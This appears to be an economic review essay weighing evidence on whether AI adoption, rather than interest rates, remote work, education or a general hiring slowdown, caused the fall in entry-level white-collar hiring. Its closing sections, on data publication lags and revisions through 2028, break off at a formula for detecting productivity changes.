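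The 2026 version adds a test of the decline in early-career employment, which also occurred in several exposed occupations in Denmark. If AI adoption were causing the decline, it should be larger at workplaces that encourage chatbots, but it wasn't. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of employment. Even if all the encouraging workplaces had seen the largest fall the estimates allow, adoption would explain only 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The overall share fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent, so adoption could account for at most about a quarter of the decline.

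This is good evidence that chatbot adoption was not the main cause of the Danish decline through 2024. It is weaker evidence that AI has little effect on labor demand, because the compared workplaces did not differ much in AI use. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7 percent used them daily. Encouragement alone raised those figures to 76 and 18 percent. If only daily use affects how many people a firm needs, the comparison measures the effect of 11 more daily users per 100 workers. A 2 percent fall in total hours, the largest fall consistent with the estimates, would mean that each additional daily user had replaced almost a fifth of a job. The data also end before companies began using AI agents widely.

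### Two American studies with opposite results

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) adds that the decline is concentrated in occupations exposed to AI and that firms increasingly leave exposed tasks out of junior job postings.

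Firms may therefore be changing beginners' jobs as well as cutting them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured the AI exposure of 9.4 million US job postings by the tasks each one described. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts in the kinds of jobs firms posted account for 52 percent of the decline, and changes in tasks within the same kinds of jobs account for another 39 percent. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score miss these changes in tasks.

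Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about junior workers. They link payment records from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' card spending and bills, to employment histories at 21,559 firms through February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Compared with similar firms that adopted later, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased their total workforce by about 10 percent on average over the next two years, and their entry-level workforce by 12 percent. Adopters that spent less showed no significant change.

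The Ramp result is hard to accept as an effect of AI. The heaviest spenders paid about $34 per employee a month and had 27 employees on average, so a typical bill was about $900 a month. By the 24th month, the estimated effect on employment was 57 percent. It seems more likely that small, fast-growing companies buy AI as they expand. For example, a start-up that has just raised money may hire ten people and subscribe to several AI services in the same month. Employment at these firms had also diverged from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption.

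These companies also employ few people. The 1,664 heaviest spenders had about 44,000 workers, so a 10 percent gain is about 4,400 jobs. Still, these firms were adding entry-level workers, which counts against the claim that firms using a lot of AI must be cutting them.

Ramp's data also cover freelancers, whom payroll records leave out. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms that were paying for freelance work through online marketplaces before ChatGPT. More than half had stopped by the second quarter of 2025. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar less spent on the marketplaces came with about 3 cents more spent on AI. Employees may have taken over some of the work, so AI did not necessarily do the same work for 3 percent of the price. The most reliant firms also spent unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the drop may be a return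 to normal. Still, freelance work is easy to cut, so a shift to AI could appear there before it does in payrolls.

### Why adopters are not a random sample

Many of the factors that lead firms to adopt AI also affect hiring. In the Ramp data, 34 percent of adopters had venture capital, compared with 10 percent of firms that never adopted, and the median adopter had been growing by 6.0 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for the median firm that never adopted. Among public companies, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that larger firms and those with more accumulated research spending are more likely to buy ChatGPT's business version. The link between adoption and growth also predates chatbots, since a French study summarized in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) found higher employment at firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020.

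Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how badly this can mislead. They studied GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on sale to large companies in January 2023, at 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38 percent of US programmers. Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022, before they could buy it. Depending on the method, the same firms appear to show that AI reduces technical employment, increases it or leaves it unchanged:

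| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm's own adoption date | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and never-adopters, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms whose contract review led them to adopt earlier | −29% | No change after one year |

The last row is the most credible because its comparison does not depend on which firms wanted AI. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve new software, and their approval is easiest to arrange when the company's existing GitHub contract comes up for review. The companies had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot earlier than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to how many programmers it planned to hire.

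A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Raymond and Dillon estimate the effect of Copilot itself by dividing the change in hiring by the change in adoption. Suppose 100 firms have their reviews, 20 of them adopt Copilot as a result, and hiring across all 100 falls by 6 percent. If the reviews affected hiring only at those 20 firms, those firms must have cut it by about 30 percent. Their estimate from quarterly data is a 29 percent drop, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

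This calculation would be wrong if contract reviews reduced hiring in some other way, for example because they coincided with annual budgets. The researchers checked for this and found that reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and that later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

Copilot reduced hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 percent but did not affect hiring of experienced ones, and departures did not increase. This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced demand for beginners, at least in programming at large companies, and the pattern of fewer hires without layoffs matches the ADP data. Copilot at the time mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, so the agents of 2026 could have a much larger effect, though not necessarily in the same direction.

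The study also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Copilot was an add-on to a product these firms already used, yet 38 percent of them hadn't bought a single license two and a half years after it went on sale. The researchers could use contract reviews for their comparison only because purchasing procedures delay adoption so much.

A 29 percent fall in technical hiring is compatible with the Danish results. The average firm in the Copilot study has about 8,300 employees, of whom about 1,040 are technical workers. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter equals about 1.5 percent of the technical staff, or 0.5 percent a month. The Danish estimates rule out changes of more than 0.5 percent a month in the rates at which workplaces create and cut jobs, so an effect of this size would be at the limit of what they could detect. The estimates for Danish software developers alone are even less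 precise.

### Effects that firm comparisons miss

A comparison between firms measures how adopters differ from other firms, which can be very different from what AI does to total employment. Suppose adopters and other firms each hire 100 beginners a year, and then one of three things happens:

- Adopters cut hiring to 80, and the 20 people they turn away find work at other firms, which now hire 120. The comparison shows a gap of 40 jobs, but total hiring hasn't changed.
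- Adopters win customers from their rivals and hire 110, while the rivals hire only 90. AI appears to create jobs, but total hiring again hasn't changed.
- Every firm expects AI to do beginners' work soon, so all of them cut hiring to 80. The comparison shows no effect, although 40 jobs have disappeared.

Humlum and Vestergaard call the effect on non-adopters the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small in Denmark. The 11 occupations they study have kept a stable 20 percent share of the economy's total hours and earnings, and 99.5 percent of non-adopters said that AI had not affected their earnings. They also argue that adopters can affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, and neither has. This is convincing for competition between firms but does not rule out a general hiring freeze in anticipation of AI, which Humlum and Vestergaard mention as a possible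 cause of the Danish decline. The survey would also miss the people most hurt by such a freeze, because it sampled only people who already had jobs.

The Copilot study allows a rough estimate of the national effect. By mid-2025, 62 percent of its firms had adopted Copilot. The group these firms belong to employs 38 percent of US programmers. If adopters employ 62 percent of the group's programmers and each cut technical hiring by 29 percent, technical hiring nationwide would be about 7 percent lower (0.62 × 0.38 × 29). The true figure would be smaller if the people adopters turned away found programming jobs elsewhere, and larger if other companies also cut hiring because of AI.

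At firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. Raymond and Dillon conclude that general conditions in the occupation, rather than firms' own use of Copilot, explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Some non-adopters may have hired less because they expected AI to replace programmers, but technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

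## Explanations other than AI for the fall in entry-level hiring

Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, one of several signs that the market for office workers was weakening before ChatGPT existed. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring spree, and remote work was becoming permanent in many offices. Each of these changes mostly affected office work, which is also the work most exposed to AI, so each could have opened a gap like the one in the ADP payroll records. These explanations differ in when the gap should have opened, which jobs it should affect, and when it should stop growing.

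### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to the steepest series of interest rate increases in four decades. Both are economists at Google, which presumably doesn't want AI blamed for lost jobs, but other researchers can check their evidence. They sorted 238 million US job postings by the same AI exposure ratings as the ADP study. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the increases began, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

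About 38 percent of workers in the most AI-exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. For example, a software start-up that relies on investors' money has to hire fewer people when that money becomes expensive.

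They also argue that companies had no time to replace anyone with AI. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers in the ADP data had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software that March, and it did not release a version with the privacy guarantees companies wanted until August. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

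Employers could have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that counts against this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match. Stated plans are weak evidence of what a firm will do, but few employers are likely to have anticipated chatbots in the spring of 2022 anyway.

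In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. They used estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Construction work, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In their August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that controlling for rate sensitivity barely changes the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles, from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and as they fell.

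The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Zens and co-authors used interest rate changes from before 2020 and mainly captured effects on industries that produce goods, so the control may miss much of what the 2022 increases did to software and finance. Their estimates also combine workers of all ages and distinguish fewer occupations than the AI ratings do. Controlling for a poorly measured cause removes only part of its effect. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work for the opposite purpose, because it found that rate increases do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

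Frank and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits. That chance is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in AI-exposed work, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. When they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the rate accounted for most of the change, and the period after ChatGPT's release had almost no additional effect. When they left out the policy rate, the same period seemed to have a large effect.

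The policy rate was close to zero until March 2022 and above 5 percent by mid-2023, so anything else that arrived in 2022 and stayed would fit the data about as well. The test by Frank and colleagues therefore relies mostly on dates, and Brynjolfsson's control relies on a doubtful measure of which jobs depend on interest rates. The continued widening of the gap is better evidence than either, because if high rates had opened the gap, lower rates should have started to close it by now. Interest rates probably explain part of the decline in 2022 and 2023, but not much of the decline since. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI.

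### Pandemic hiring and earlier trends

If pandemic overhiring explained the fall, employment in exposed jobs should have risen, returned to its old level and stayed there. In the ADP records, it kept falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked young people's employment in the most exposed quintile of jobs relative to the least exposed quintile from 2018 onward. By mid-2020 this relative employment was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level, and it has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below that level. It was already back to roughly its 2018–19 level when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the end of the boom explains almost none of the fall since then.

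Much of the 13-point rise to the mid-2020 peak probably came from losses in less exposed jobs, so "over-hiring" is also a poor description of that peak. Shops and restaurants were laying people off at the time, while many office workers kept their jobs and worked from home. The technology hiring spree peaked later, in early 2022. It cannot explain much of the gap, because the estimate hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

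The same check counts against a change in US tax law as the explanation. Until 2022, companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent it. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction over five years. A firm that earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' salaries makes no profit, but if it can deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it owes tax on at least $800,000. The rule therefore gives firms a good reason to hire fewer programmers, but not to hire fewer receptionists. Frank and colleagues list the rule as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

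Their strongest evidence of a pre-trend comes from the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million graduates. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of the jobs started in some month but only 8 percent of the jobs most exposed to AI, its job gap would be −20 percent. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path, taking more than their share of exposed jobs for about four months after graduation before the difference faded. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already doing worse than this months before ChatGPT's release. They also got less than their share of well-paid jobs, and this pattern was, if anything, clearer than the one for AI exposure. Their difficulties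 therefore extended beyond jobs that AI might do.

Unemployment risk in exposed occupations rose during 2022 and then leveled off, although AI kept improving. Frank and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with AI as the cause. Their argument is reasonable for people who have lost jobs, but benefit claims, like those in California, are a poor measure of entry-level hiring. The LinkedIn data on job start dates end in December 2024, before the ADP gap most recently widened.

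Some of their results on pay fit an AI effect better. Before ChatGPT's release, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed to AI earned more than otherwise similar graduates, but afterward this premium was about 70 percent smaller. The salaries are estimates from a commercial model, not payroll figures. But graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster after the release, which would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless. Students choose their own courses, though, and the effects are small.

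### Education

Many graduates work in jobs exposed to AI, so anything that damages the job market for graduates can look like an effect of AI. For example, students who spent part of their degree online during the pandemic may have learned less. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) suggests that freezes on federal hiring and delays in science grants may also have left new PhDs without jobs. Since early 2022, unemployment has risen more sharply among 25- to 34-year-olds with advanced degrees than in any other combination of age and education, although the samples are small.

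Controlling for education changes the ADP estimate far more than controlling for interest rates does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles falls from 18 points to 9. The standard error of the smaller estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 points to just past zero, which includes both no AI effect and the full 18 points. In their sample of firms observed since 2021, the same control reduces the difference from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6.

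Controlling for whether occupations hire graduates may remove part of AI's own effect. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of entry-level jobs in accounting and market research, which hire graduates, and none in roofing and cleaning, which mostly don't. Comparing the first two occupations with the last two correctly shows a 20 percent loss due to AI. Comparing accounting only with market research, because both hire graduates, shows no loss. But the figures would be the same if AI had done nothing and employers had simply lost interest in graduates, and in that case the comparison showing no loss due to AI would be the correct one.

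Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI mainly replaces the codified knowledge that a degree provides. If so, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures its exposure to AI, so they treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. The ADP data contain few direct comparisons that could narrow this range, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates.

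Jobs that seldom require a degree are a better test of AI's effect. Among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, young people's employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed ones. Worse university teaching or a shortage of research grants would not produce that pattern. Among occupations in which more than 70 percent are graduates, however, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made little difference. Something broader than AI may well be hurting graduates, and some of the better evidence that AI matters comes from clerical workers without degrees.

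### Remote work

The most serious rival to AI may be working from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes beginners less attractive to employers. A firm hires a beginner partly for the experienced worker that person will become, and people learn more slowly when they seldom see their colleagues. Supervising them also takes up more of the experienced staff's time. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the share of hires that goes to juniors is

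junior share = 1 / (1 + k × value of a senior hire / value of a junior hire)

where k compares how steeply recruiting costs rise for the two groups. If k is 1 and a senior hire is worth 1.5 times as much to the firm as a junior one, juniors get 40 percent of the jobs. If remote work lowers the value of juniors until the ratio is 2, they get 33 percent.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They measured each occupation's exposure to remote work by how many of its job postings offered it in 2021 and 2022. Occupations rank in much the same order on this measure as on AI exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Researchers who look only at AI exposure may therefore be attributing effects of remote work to AI. The table shows how much the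 junior share of new hires changed by 2023–25, in percentage points, when exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Exposure | Level of comparison | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | States and occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | States and occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | Firms and occupations | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI | Firms and occupations | −1.59 | −0.45 |

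Each explanation looks strong when tested alone, but when both are included, remote work keeps most of its estimated effect and AI loses more than two-thirds of its own. Lambert and Schindler found a similar ranking in most of their checks, including some that measured AI exposure by people's use of Claude. They also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from juniors by 1.0 to 1.3 points, compared with firms whose mix of occupations had similar exposure to AI and remote work. They cite an estimate by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais that remote work can account for 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

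Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce Lambert and Schindler's main result in the ADP records. When they controlled for the same measure of remote work, which the two had shared with them, the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points. They then followed the original method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires.

The two studies may disagree partly because they define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use seniority levels that a data company infers from job titles and career histories, mostly on LinkedIn, while the ADP replication uses workers' ages. If a firm renames its "junior developers" as "developers" and keeps hiring 23-year-olds, the first measure may fall while the second stays the same. Nobody has shown that this happened often enough to explain the disagreement.

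Remote work also does not easily explain the pattern in jobs that people cannot do from home. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among these jobs, which include bank tellers and receptionists. The timing also fits poorly, because offices emptied in 2020 but the junior share of hires did not drop sharply until late 2022, in all four countries. Lambert and Schindler think the delay reflects the time it took for emergency arrangements to become permanent. That is plausible, but they and others find it hard to accept the opposite mismatch for AI, in which hiring falls before firms have adopted the technology. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out a large effect of AI, and their data end in 2025.

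Remote work and AI may also have reduced entry-level hiring together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. A manager who has learned to send a trainee written instructions and receive a finished spreadsheet can send the same instructions to an AI model. If Deming is right, part of the decline can't be attributed to either cause alone, because AI could replace those beginners only after remote work had reorganized their jobs.

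Controlling for interest rates, education and remote work together reduces the ADP difference to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Controlling for education alone reduces it to 9 points, so education accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The case for a large AI role therefore depends mostly on whether a job's share of graduates is a separate cause of the fall in hiring or another measure of exposure to AI.

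### A general slowdown in hiring

According to Fortune, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes young people's difficulties to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. When companies hire and lay off few people, workers who already have jobs hardly notice, but people looking for their first job do. Fewer entry-level jobs also open up, because fewer employees leave for other companies. Normally, when a senior analyst leaves for a rival, a junior analyst moves up and a graduate takes the junior's place.

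This explains why beginners suffer more than experienced workers, but not the gap in the ADP data between beginners in exposed and less exposed jobs. Differences in the age at which people start work could account for some of that gap. Suppose an occupation that requires a degree, where everyone starts at 22, cuts hiring by a fifth. Over four years, its 100 workers aged 22 to 25 shrink to 80 even if nobody quits. An occupation where everyone starts at 18 could make the same cut and still have 100 workers in that age group, because they were all hired before the cut. The result is a 20 percent gap, about as large as the one in the ADP data, even though both occupations cut hiring equally and neither did so because of AI.

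Real occupations differ much less than these two, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have evidence that the starting age is not the main cause. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires. Still, the example shows how an ordinary slowdown can add to the gap.

Job postings partly support the explanation that hiring slowed generally. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that within the most exposed occupations, junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner. Researchers at the New York Fed reached a similar conclusion, according to Frank and colleagues. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. But postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, because a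 firm can keep advertising for junior engineers while hiring fewer of them. The Copilot study, which counted hires, found that firms cut hiring of junior engineers but not of experienced ones.

Hiring has also been weak in jobs that AI cannot do. The Roosevelt Institute reports that summer hiring of teenagers, for jobs such as lifeguarding, was very slow in 2025. By May 2026 teenage summer hiring looked more normal and overall hiring was well above expectations, but the ADP gap still widened over the year to June. One good month proves little, but if hiring keeps recovering and young people in exposed jobs do not benefit, a general slowdown will become a much weaker explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

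### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate that covers all these causes together. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026), an Axios article. If employment had continued on its 2005–19 path, the country would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more.

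White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for less than half of the white-collar shortfall. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added above the April 2023 level if the old trend had continued, so their number depends on how far one trusts a trend that ended before the pandemic. If the projection starts from actual employment in 2019, assuming growth about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before eliminates the whole shortfall. An aging workforce could account for some of that slower growth without any effect from AI.

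Subtracting actual employment from a trend measures the combined effect of everything that has changed since the trend ended. A bank that stopped hiring because of interest rates, a software company that hired too many people in 2021 and a law firm that gave its junior work to AI all add to the 1.5 million shortfall. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

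In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. A slowdown that affected all industries equally would not produce that difference, but remote work could, since it is also common in the industries that use AI most.

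## Publication lags, revisions and the size of effect the data can detect

New data should settle some of these arguments, but little of it will arrive before 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes productivity figures about five weeks after a quarter ends. It released the figures for the second quarter of 2026 on August 6 and for the third on November 5, according to Newsroom America. On that schedule, only four more quarters will be available by January 1, 2028, ending with the third quarter of 2027. Those four will be the least reliable because statistical agencies will not have finished revising them.

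### What will be public by January 1, 2028

The table assumes that every publisher keeps to its usual schedule.

| Statistic | Usual delay | Latest data by January 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Four weeks | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Labor productivity | Five weeks | Third quarter of 2027 |
| National TFP | Three months | 2026 |
| TFP by industry | Eleven months | 2026 |
| Unemployment and payroll jobs | Three weeks | November 2027 |
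| Job counts from unemployment insurance records | Five months | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Final correction of payroll jobs to those records | Eleven months | March 2026 |
| American Community Survey | Nine months | 2026 |
| ADP's dashboard of young workers | One to two months | October or November 2027 |

BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out in November 2026, so the figures for 2027 should appear around November 2028. If labor productivity jumps in 2027, economists will not know by the end of that year how much came from better ways of working and how much from the equipment in new data centers.

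Another government shutdown could delay the data further. The fall 2025 shutdown delayed that year's third-quarter productivity figures until January 2026. A similar delay in 2027 would leave three new quarters of data instead of four. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026), the labor economist Guy Berger notes that Congress had removed the risk of another shutdown only until December 2026.

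### Revisions to output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. On November 25 it raised the figure to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than it had first estimated, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

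BLS reported productivity growth of 3.6 percent for that quarter before this change. Business produces roughly three-quarters of GDP. If all the extra output came from business and hours stay as first reported, quarterly productivity growth would rise to about 4.8 percent, and year-over-year growth would rise from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent. The year-over-year figure would then be almost the same as in the second quarter, instead of clearly lower.

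The second-quarter figures were revised in a similar way. In August, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at 1.5 percent. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 2.2 percent. BLS first reported productivity growth of 1.4 percent for the quarter, but by November 5 the figure was 2.1 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St. Early estimates can also be too high, as was the one Brynjolfsson used for late 2025.

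BEA can check GDP against gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn from production and in principle equals GDP. Gross domestic income grew at a 4.4 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, so the strong GDP figure is probably not due to measurement error.

Larger revisions come once a year, when BEA adds more complete records. The update of September 30, 2026, opened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 to revision, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. If BEA follows the same pattern, it will not revise the second and third quarters of 2027 this way until September 2028.

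### Revisions to jobs and hours

Productivity figures also depend on hours worked, which BLS estimates largely from a monthly survey of employers. The surveyed employers account for about 26 percent of US jobs, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office. In an annual correction called a benchmark revision, BLS adjusts the survey's estimates to match unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs.

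BLS can revise a single month's jobs figure several times. It first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023. It later changed that estimate to 157,000, then 236,000, then 184,000 and finally, a year and a half after the first report, 148,000.

Recent benchmark revisions have been unusually large. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, gives the change to the number of jobs in March of each year:

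- 2024: 598,000 fewer jobs.
- 2025: 898,000 fewer jobs.
- 2026: 79,000 fewer jobs, a preliminary estimate.

The 2025 revision removed about 0.5 percent of all jobs. If those jobs never existed, the country produced the same output with about 0.5 percent fewer hours, and productivity grew about half a point more that year than BLS had first reported. The 2024 revision removed 0.4 percent of jobs and had nearly as large an effect. The larger inputs in the Hulten calculation implied a total gain from AI of close to half a point a year, so a single revision could make an AI effect of that size appear or disappear.

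The corrected figures may not be the accurate ones. Berger (2026) points out in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that the main problem in the 2025 revision was that firms reported different job counts to the survey and to the insurance system. Baker finds some support for the idea that unauthorized immigrants missing from the insurance reports explain the difference. The 2025 revision was 0.9 percent in hotels and restaurants, which employ many immigrants, compared with 0.6 percent overall in the preliminary figures, and the revision for 2026 shrank after immigration fell. If this explanation is right, the resulting error in productivity is no longer growing.

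Large revisions usually come at economic turning points. The 2009 revision removed 902,000 jobs after the housing collapse, and the 2006 revision added 752,000 at the peak of the boom. One reason is that BLS cannot immediately survey new firms or tell which firms that stop responding have closed, so it estimates both with a model based on past patterns. BLS improved this model in February 2026. But if AI suddenly led to many more start-ups or closures, past patterns would be a poor guide, and the first job figures could be least accurate during that period.

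BLS will apply the March 2026 benchmark in February 2027 and the March 2027 benchmark in February 2028. On January 1, 2028, growth in hours in all four new quarters will therefore still be based on the employer survey. BLS should publish a preliminary estimate of the March 2027 revision around August 2027, which will allow a rough correction to the first two of those quarters.

### Fewer people answer the surveys

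According to GAO, the response rate for the Current Population Survey (CPS) fell from 87 percent in October 2015 to 69 percent in September 2025, and the rate for the employer survey fell from 62 to 42 percent over the same period. After the government shutdown, the CPS rate dropped to 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*.

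Fewer responses make the survey's estimates noisier. The CPS still samples 60,000 eligible households, as it did in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) estimates that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, compared with 2,100 twenty years ago. Fewer than 50 changed answers can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Twenty years ago, detecting a change of 0.18 points in that rate took one month of data, and now it takes two months. In April 2025, BLS relaxed its standard for the monthly change that must be statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

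The CPS response rate could fall in 2027. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts 2026), an Atlanta Fed article, compares households that joined the CPS before and after the shutdown. Among the newer households, response rates were below the earlier trend in 12 of the 13 available combinations of month and entry group. The overall rate was back on trend by February 2026, but only because the older households were responding more often than expected. The last of those older households will leave the sample by January 2027. If newer households keep responding less, the CPS will be less precise throughout 2027, the year in which the fast-takeoff scenario has its first large effects on jobs.

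Because of the shutdown, interviewers also collected no CPS data for October 2025, and this gap is permanent. Year-over-year measures are therefore missing for October 2026 too.

BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to bias. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covers the years since 2021. Miller and Pitts cite research by Cai and Baker, who found that people without jobs were more likely to miss later interviews, which would make unemployment look too low. Young people may be especially easy to lose, because interviewers return to the same address and do not follow people who move, such as a graduate who gives up an apartment after failing to find work.

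As a remedy, BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let people answer the CPS online. GAO gives 2027 as the starting date, with possible delays for lack of money. But people may answer questions about job searches differently on a screen than in conversation, so BLS wants to run the online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months before using it in official figures. Without that overlap, nobody could tell whether a jump in young people's unemployment came from the labor market or from the new questionnaire.

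The CPS understated the 2024 population by 2.9 million because official projections missed recent immigrants, the same problem that led to the reweighting of the American Community Survey. The error had little effect on unemployment rates, but it affects comparisons of the number of young workers in 2022 and 2027.

In 2025 the administration eliminated three committees of outside experts and data users that had advised BLS. Berger considers political tampering with the statistical agencies a growing risk. But 12 of the 14 specialists GAO interviewed found the jobs report accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions. They are probably right, but detecting an early effect of AI requires more precision than most such decisions do.

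### How large a change in productivity growth would be visible

Even perfectly measured productivity would vary from quarter to quarter. A standard formula gives the number of quarters needed to detect a change in the trend:

quarters needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

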